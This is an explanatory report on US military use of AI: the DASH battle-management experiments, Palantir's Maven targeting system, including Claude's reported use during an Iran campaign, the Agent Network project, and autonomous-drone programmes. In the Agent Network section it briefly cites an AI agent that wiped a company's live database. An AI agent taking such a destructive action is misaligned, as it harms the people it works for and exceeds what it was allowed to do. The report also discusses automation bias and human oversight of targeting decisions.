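Language models can start from ordinary written orders. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system from the US Army's research laboratory that takes a mission in text and images, along with excerpts from military doctrine in its prompt. The system writes courses of action for a commander to review and can revise them during the mission. Goecks and Waytowich compared it with a human expert and with software trained by trial and error, in a version of the computer game StarCraft II adapted to resemble a military operation.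 The game is much more orderly than a war because its rules are fixed and the software has reliable information about its own forces.

Other uses of language models are more routine. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that summarising and generating text have the most direct military uses. They reached this conclusion partly by asking Microsoft's Copilot what language models could do for a military and critically assessing its answers. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) mentions an offline assistant that answers questions about enemy equipment, and tools that write training scenarios. Researchers at a PLA university have also worked on a model for staff work.

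There is still little evidence that language models can plan. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites simulated crises in which leading models produced strategic responses to an adversary, and suggests that they may become important in planning. But a model that performs competently in a simulated crisis can still write a plan that fails because a tanker is at the wrong airfield, and the text can be fluent even when the numbers in it are wrong.

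AI agents partly address this problem. An agent is a program in which a language model can call other software, read the result and choose the next step. It might look up which tankers are available, run a route planner, find that the bomber would run out of fuel and try another route. The plan is then based on real data, if the agent retrieves the right data. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such tool and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

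### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public comparison of such software with human crews comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The crews are battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In each two-week experiment in Las Vegas, software teams built tools and battle managers tried them on simulated problems. The Air Force's model of command contains 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each of the first three experiments tested one.

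| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Deciding which actions are possible against an object | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generating complete courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |
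| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six problems in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Battle management by a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | Faster, without a figure | No figure |

MilitarySpot reports that four companies and a military coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers for DASH 1. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes their tools as "agentic AI". The task was to work out which actions toward an object were possible, permissible and desirable, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The object might need to be resupplied rather than attacked.

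In DASH 2, seven teams built tools that ranked the available weapons for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* explains that the developers first watched crews work without help, and that the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software. The software was faster, but the Air Force's figures for the speedup vary widely. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that it produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times faster per option. Measured by the time to deliver a set of options, it was 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines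 made recommendations 16 times faster.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reading one tool's solutions in the same time would have about 0.6 seconds for each, so the software's ranking would determine which options people looked at. Under time pressure, people may also accept the top option without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

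Checking the software's recommendations matters because its mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. An operator would need to know the weapon well to notice the mistake. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. That figure is an estimate, and the Air Force did not report testing the fix. Claude blamed the mistakes on the short development time, which left no room for proper checks.

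In DASH 3, seven teams with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human crews' plans, and that the software was up to 90% faster. The 90% figure may come from a different measurement than the fall from 19 minutes to under one minute, which would be a cut of about 95%.

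The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) names the scorers, sets out their criteria, gives the number of plans or says whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. Ohlund's team ran the experiment as part of a programme to bring such tools into service, so scores from an outside panel that did not know the plans' origin would be much more convincing.

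The comparison also favoured the software. It compared the best of several tools with a typical human performance. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, an hour to solve them and about 20 pages of documents to absorb. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software got the same documents, but people at the company with the best tool had already cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use.

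The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which was the source of Claude's example from DASH 2. Staff added some weather effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from the language models), but a small, verified set of documents makes hallucinations less likely. He also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

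DASH 3 therefore gives good evidence that software can draft plans quickly and that many of the drafts are usable when the data is clean. It gives weaker evidence that software plans better than an experienced staff on familiar problems. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and found it a good starting point.

The May 2026 experiment, called MASH because it combined multiple decisions, linked the three earlier tasks. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies supplied the three tools in each simulation, and the Air Force's research laboratory wrote the software that passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Linking tools can compound their errors. If three tools were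 each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time.

Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* calls the crews in MASH "expert evaluators". The developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement is sensible for improving software, but it is a poor test of performance because the evaluators help shape the product they are judging. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one problem a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the tool, but by then the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed.

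In the July 2026 experiment, the Air Force again compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Software from its research laboratory measured how each run went and immediately showed the results to crews and developers. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* doesn't give the share of plans that would have worked. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be closer to real command but much harder to score.

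The Air Force says that a person will always make the final decision. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that crews are beginning to see the difference between being in the loop and on the loop. He uses "on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, and a person then makes "some final decisions". Under the usual definition, however, a person who must approve each attack is still in the loop.

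## Which targeting and planning software does the US military use?

The main targeting software that American commanders use in war is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. This decision-support system gathers intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could attack them, and a person orders the strike. The tools that companies tested in the DASH experiments were not yet ready for operations.

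### From drone video to fire control

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching the video feeds. Maven's engineers built image-recognition software to flag objects of interest, so that analysts could look at those moments first. A week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Accuracy figures of this kind give little indication of how many alerts were false.

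Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main company on the project, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The project then moved from analysing video to directing fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) traces this change to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, selecting the lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to units, which eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. MeriTalk reports that one digital targeting run in the first exercise, in December 2020, took 743 minutes (more than twelve hours).

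At least 21 companies worked on the software, in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Some soldiers doubted at first that AI would be useful to artillery. Even after they came to rely on it, operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Once, a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and the soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. This check depends on operators having used the software long enough to notice when it gets worse.

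"Maven" now refers to two products, and press reports often mix up their figures. In 2022 the Pentagon gave the image-recognition work to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains that NGA Maven analyses images, while Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many kinds of intelligence. The Smart System also displays what NGA Maven detects.

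### What the operator sees

Journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS, reports that in 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The system can also take in social media posts and reports on which friendly units are ready to fight.

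Before Maven, officers had to collect this information from separate systems, some of which produced only paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

The Smart System puts the data on one map. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The system's AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a munition and an aircraft or other weapon platform for each target. The user can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

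Suppose the software puts a yellow box around a truck that looks like a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the label, and the system lists a jet twelve minutes away, an armed drone twenty minutes away and a rocket battery that could hit the truck in four minutes. If the truck is about to leave, the battery looks best. But the map can only show what is in the data, so if nobody has entered the clinic next door as a no-strike site, the user won't see the blue outline that marks such sites.

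Palantir does not appear to have published how the recommender scores its options. Outsiders can't tell how the score balances a faster strike against using a scarcer missile, for example, or whether it includes the risk to civilians.

Tools that use language models came later. One answers questions about documents that users upload, another lets users set up assistants with access to their unit's information, and a third lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. It is much harder to test how well they help with intent, because intent is hard to judge in general.

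CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. The evidence for greater speed is fairly good, but the evidence that judgement doesn't suffer is much weaker, because CSIS relies partly on Palantir's own documents and gives no error rates.

### Users and permanent status

Public counts of Maven's users are not all consistent. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. His figures imply fewer than 5,000 users in March 2024, although the two men may have been counting different products.

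James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that over 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most of these users probably don't choose targets. The Pentagon is also giving Maven to the National Guard Bureau, for example, and Stanley mentioned in May only "hundreds" of people working in shared workspaces at the same time.

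Maven has long relied on temporary contracts. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A combatant command runs all US forces in one region or for one kind of task. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The $13 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline is the Pentagon's entire budget for AI and autonomy, not Maven's budget, and most of it is for unmanned aircraft.

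On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Smart System a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), republishing a Reuters report, says he also moved oversight from the NGA to Stanley's office and put the Army in charge of future contracts. ExecutiveGov's *Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth on NGA Maven, GEOINT AI* says NGA Maven already had this status, which is why some older articles also call Maven a programme of record.

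Feinberg's deadline was 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the change took effect, but it is clearly not planning to drop the software. In August a Pentagon memo ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's products and allowed up to $244 million of work without competing bids. Wakeman (2026) points out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that the memo does not give the justifications that such contracts require.

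### Where the headline numbers come from

News stories about Maven usually repeat the same three figures. One is a goal, one comes from exercises and one comes from a war.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Probasco, August 2024, on the hopes of Army leaders; Whitworth repeated it in May 2025 | Decisions by firing units to choose or dismiss a target | Goal |
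| 20 people doing the work of 2,000 | Probasco, August 2024; Whitworth repeated it in May 2025 | Staff in a targeting cell | Result of exercises |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS, which does not name an official | Targets that US forces struck in Iran with Maven's help | Reported combat use, but Maven's share is unknown |

The Army's goal was for soldiers to make 1,000 decisions an hour, but Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, reported in 2026 that Maven "can generate" 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The article says that Whitworth announced this as NGA director at a Palantir conference in March 2026. But he had retired in November 2025, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Manson's book, and he had already talked about the 1,000 decisions at a conference in St. Louis in May 2025, where he called it a "vision".

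Meeting the goal would leave people very little time for each decision. If twenty people divided 1,000 decisions equally and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision to finish in an hour. If two people had to agree on each decision, they would have 36 seconds.

The second figure compares the 18th Airborne Corps with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco reports that the corps matched the cell's performance with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. She deliberately left out operational details, so readers can't tell how performance was measured. The corps was also firing at practice targets rather than fighting a war. The count of 20 excludes supporting staff, such as the company engineers Probasco saw working beside the soldiers. The comparison is good evidence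 that the corps needed far fewer people, but not that it needed exactly 99% fewer.

The third figure is the closest to measured use, but sources describe it differently. CSIS writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Tom's Hardware writes that Maven helped process 1,000 targets. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that the software produced more than 1,000 "strike options" on the first day. These counts measure different things, because a planner may look at five options for one target and use none of them.

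Software was also only one reason for the high count. An air force can study fixed targets such as radar stations for months before a war and attack many of them on the first night, if it has enough aircraft and missiles ready. Maven may have helped to prepare those target lists, but the first-day total does not show how fast Maven can deal with a target discovered that day.

CSIS describes 1,000 targets a day as ten times what was possible before the Smart System. NGA officials told Manson, in an account Hvylya also summarises, that image recognition had raised the number from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war, or some 340 a day, which does not support the 5,000 figure. On the busy first day they struck about 42 targets an hour, far below the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour,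 though that goal includes decisions not to attack.

### Maven in the war against Iran

Officials have said on the record that Maven played a large part in Operation Epic Fury. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform "enabled" the strikes on those 13,000 targets. His written statement says that they cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but later says that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he did not define them.

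Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the campaign, said in a briefing on 11 March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to search large amounts of data in seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes the briefing and describes a talk Stanley gave the next day at a Palantir conference. Stanley said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

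According to Pentagon figures reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89% from one month to the next. The most text its language models handled in a day rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). With 50,000 users, that would average 400,000 tokens each, more than a heavy user of commercial tools gets through in a day. People can't have typed or read all of this themselves, so much of it was probably long intelligence reports that software fed to the models.

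These figures show that staffs used Maven heavily, but not what they used it for. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. The Pentagon also does not appear to have said how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found first, how many were already on a list, or how often officers rejected its suggestions. A count of targets struck also doesn't show whether they were the right ones. On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab.

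Palantir, which sells the software, has made the largest claim. In an interview summarised by Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar, who helps run the company, called the war the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI.

It is harder to establish what commercial language models did in the war. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude had powered all of the Smart System's language-model functions up to the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the department depended on a single AI vendor. In March 2026 CBS News reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's products in Iran, though it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over terms of use. A Bloomberg report that NDTV carried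 in June also mentions their use in Iran operations.

There is good evidence that Claude was available inside Maven during the war, and consistent press reporting that staffs used it for operations there. The evidence that it helped choose particular targets is much weaker. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He adds that it can read damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes. He is describing what the system can do, and does not identify a strike in Iran that began with such a list.

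The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's products, a period that would have ended around early September 2026. In May it cleared eight other suppliers for its secure networks, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, KTNV reports. It is unclear which of their models now run inside Maven. Staffs would need to retest their tools after a change of model, because a new model may answer the same prompts differently.

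### Intelligence reports with no human author

Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to a Tom's Hardware passage reprinted by SoylentNews. "No human hands" would take part in filling in the template or sending out the product, and he wanted to use the method for more than targeting.

The NGA had started by the time he retired. According to Hvylya, it had approved two AI models for targeting and was producing some machine-generated products by November 2025. The agency does not appear to have confirmed that it met the June 2026 date, or to have published how accurate these products are.

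Whitworth's plan removes one check on intelligence reports, but it does not by itself take people out of the decision to fire, because a report is not an order to attack. An analyst who writes a report by hand can see that a "missile launcher" is really a crane and leave it out. Under the plan, the first person to read the report works for the commander who receives it. That reader may have less time and less practice with satellite images than the analyst, and may assume that somebody at the agency has already checked it. A clear label and a link to the original image would help.

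### Agent Network

Maven mostly relies on users to look at the map or ask a question, while Agent Network is meant to monitor for changes continuously. In January 2026, the Pentagon listed Agent Network as one of seven priority AI projects. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon's announcement gave its uses as campaign planning, battle management and decision support.

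The Pentagon launched the project on 25 June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents will continuously scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. Stanley's office leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The first uses will include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Officials have not explained the phrase, which might mean working out where a mobile launcher will go next, for example, or which sites an enemy is about to use.

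The Pentagon says that Agent Network, like its other AI, does not select or strike targets by itself. That makes it a decision-support system, but its agents still determine what reaches the commander. If they process 10,000 reports overnight and present three options in the morning, the commander can reject all three but can't easily know what the agents left out.

The announcement describes plans, including testing during development and fielding, but gives no results or figures. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several doubts about whether agents are ready for this work. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and that it can't avoid producing false output when a task needs more. Handing calculations to ordinary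 software solves only part of this problem for agents.

Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, thinks Sikka's side underestimates agents. He says he has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about agents that are confidently wrong, and cites a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that many offices are now building their own agents, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. That may turn out to be the larger problem, because a general can ask for tests of one central system but may not know about an agent that a captain built last week.

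### The Joint Fires Network and links between the services

Each of these tools is more useful if it works across the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Space Force. Suppose an Air Force plane finds an enemy ship in the Philippine Sea, and the nearest weapon is a Marine missile battery on an island. If the two services use separate systems, someone may have to read the ship's position over the phone or retype it. The ship keeps moving in the meantime, and a typing error can send the missile to the wrong place.

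The Joint Fires Network is a battle-management platform meant to deal with this problem, particularly in the Pacific. "Joint fires" is the military's term for artillery, missiles and air-dropped weapons that several services use together. CSIS describes the network as a complement to Maven. In its 2027 budget, the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for the two together, a figure that does not show how much would go to each. There is much less public information about the network's performance than about Maven's.

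Both programmes are part of an older plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, through which the Pentagon wants sensors and weapons from any service, and from allies, to share data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this work and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's efforts and that restrictive data rules hindered the work. Feinberg's memo asked officials to consider putting Maven under one office for the whole plan.

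The existing links have mostly come from exercises. Several services and commands connected their own software to Maven during a Scarlet Dragon exercise in October 2021. The Space Force's operations followed in February 2023, and NATO members took part later that year. Maven can show users only the data they are cleared to see, which makes it easier to include allies. At Scarlet Dragon in December 2025, participants tested drones and counter-drone defences while sharing targeting data through Maven, according to the Department of War. Outside the exercises, European Command has made Maven its main command display, and Stanley's office has been installing smaller Maven-linked computers with forward units in the Middle East.

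Parts of Palantir's platform can also be automated so that, once a person approves a target, the system completes the connection from the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan reports this in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with the company in May 2026. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. If the weapon then attacks only that target, it is semi-autonomous under the US definition, even though the soldier's approval may be the only human action in the attack.

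## How is the US building autonomous forces?

Maven and Agent Network help commanders direct the forces they already have. The Pentagon also wants thousands of cheap unmanned vehicles, and software that lets a few people command them. It has reorganised this effort repeatedly since 2023, and its plans have grown much faster than its confirmed deliveries.

### Replicator

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme on 28 August 2023. She promised that the military would field several thousand autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, and numerous enough to offset the PLA's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. One of the first systems chosen for the programme was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then crashes into it.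 The Pentagon secured about $500 million for the first year.

According to press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. That autumn, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and that others cost too much or took too long to build in bulk. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers.

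Navy tests off California exposed similar software problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a test and another had hit it and run over its deck. In a separate test that May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's coordination software failed, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anduril replied that it expects failures when it tests new products quickly. That defence is reasonable for a prototype, but Hicks had promised vehicles that troops could use by that summer.

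### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its budget

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. According to CSIS, DAWG's first budget was $225 million and its request for fiscal 2027 is roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

Congress has not granted that request. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion through the regular defence budget and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that none of the congressional spending bills relied on the reconciliation money, and lists the group's $54.6 billion among the biggest losses if that money is not approved.

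| Stage | Amount for the group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First budget, late 2025 | $225 million | Available to spend |
| Request for fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested, and dependent on reconciliation |
| House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | $1 billion | Approved in committee in June 2026, but not law |

The $1 billion in the House Appropriations Committee's bill would be more than four times the group's first budget but less than 2% of the request. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the committee called paying for major defence purchases through reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending panel, said that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". By late 2026 the effort to pass one appeared to have reached a dead end, according to a news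 summary alongside Defense Daily's *Army Seeks Industry’s Aerial Resupply Drones For Expanded JTAARS Effort*.

Even if Congress approves the money, the drones may take a long time to arrive. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law in 2025, the government had committed only half of that law's defence money to contracts and other obligations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives that figure as one reason to prefer steady annual funding.

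In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that as a fallback it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Congress might well resist, since many members represent states with factories that build the conventional weapons.

Deliveries are harder to establish than budgets. In September the Pentagon claimed that Drone Dominance, its programme for buying cheap drones in bulk, had delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury. Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) doesn't break this number down by type or give the number used in combat. A "robotic system" may also be a drone that a soldier steers by hand, so the claim is weak evidence of autonomy.

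### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth conceded in a memo of 29 June 2026 that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), put DAWG and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force under a single manager, who can set technical standards, redirect money and order the services to prioritise drone contracts, but can't command forces in operations. The manager's authority covers boats, ground vehicles, swarming software and aircraft of up to about 600 kilograms, but excludes the largest existing programmes.

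The memo also lets the manager decide when a system is ready for mass production, oversee its operational tests and halt its fielding. This could save months of argument between offices. But an office under pressure to deliver drones quickly has a reason to declare them ready too soon.

Three months later, on 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a combatant command under a four-star officer that would be responsible for autonomous warfare across all the services. In April he had told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, which would have sat inside an existing one. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the new command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. Hegseth named the project after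 the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army, though Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France later won the war.

Vincent obtained a one-page memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser set a target of "Initial Operational Capability" by 1 October 2027. This term usually means an organisation can do part of its job. Vincent reports no test for whether the command has reached that point. The earlier deadlines are easier to check. The team was to send guidance to the services by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027.

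Sources differ on how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The National Law Review disagrees, and its reading fits the precedent of US Space Command, which President Trump re-established in 2019.

| Step | Whose agreement it needs, on the National Law Review's reading |
|---|---|
| Creating the command | The president, who must notify Congress within 60 days |
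| Appointing its four-star commander | The Senate |
| Giving it its own budget and buying powers | Probably Congress, through a new law |

The last step would most affect how quickly the command could get drones to troops. Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and can buy equipment for its own forces. Without those powers, the new command would depend on the services to buy what it needs.

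The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed something close to Hegseth's plan. Section 917 of its annual defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational tests, but with narrower buying powers than Hegseth's plan. The House version has no such section. As of September, Congress had not passed the bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026). West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let the command start work, but a later secretary could take back delegated powers more easily than powers set in law.

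In a letter of 19 October, the two men promised that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in bulk and which to drop. Commanders in the Pacific and Europe could choose different mixes of vehicles. The letter gave no start date for operational testing, according to MeriTalk.

On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to create a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to field some systems faster, by fiscal 2028, including autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires". The Army has also chosen Carnegie Robotics to fit heavy supply trucks with self-driving equipment and wants a unit to have prototypes by mid-fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

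Not all of the Army is moving toward drone warfare. Shortly before Hegseth's speech, an Army unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare received orders to become an ordinary infantry battalion again. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reports that lawmakers from both parties asked the Army why. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects all the initiatives Hegseth announced to "face a long process".

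### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

A new command alone doesn't solve Replicator's problem of getting drones from different makers to work together. AeroVironment and Anduril, for example, each sell coordination software that CSIS says works only with the seller's own drones. CSIS calls buying drones "the easy part" and thinks coordinating them is harder, though Replicator's record suggests that buying them isn't easy either.

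The Pentagon hopes to coordinate its autonomous vehicles with the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns one person's order into tasks for a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a competition to develop it on 13 January, with prizes of up to $100 million. Companies had twelve days to enter. They compete in increasingly difficult rounds, and those that fail a round drop out.

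The operator should be able to give orders by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of DAWG, wanted operators to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus or programming.

Suppose an operator on an island has six aerial drones, four boats and two ground vehicles. She types an order to watch a nearby strait until dawn, keep five kilometres away from a fishing port and report any missile boats. The software might send the aerial drones out in shifts, because none can stay up all night, station one boat halfway as a radio relay, and use the ground vehicles to guard the launch site. The operator has set the goal, the limits and the end time, leaving the software to choose the vehicles and routes, perhaps by auction.

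That order doesn't involve an attack, but others could. If the operator tells the fleet to sink two particular missile boats at a pier, she has selected the targets. If she tells it to sink any missile boat that enters the strait, and nobody approves each attack, the software selects the targets, which makes the fleet an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. The two orders may feel much the same to the operator because each is a single sentence.

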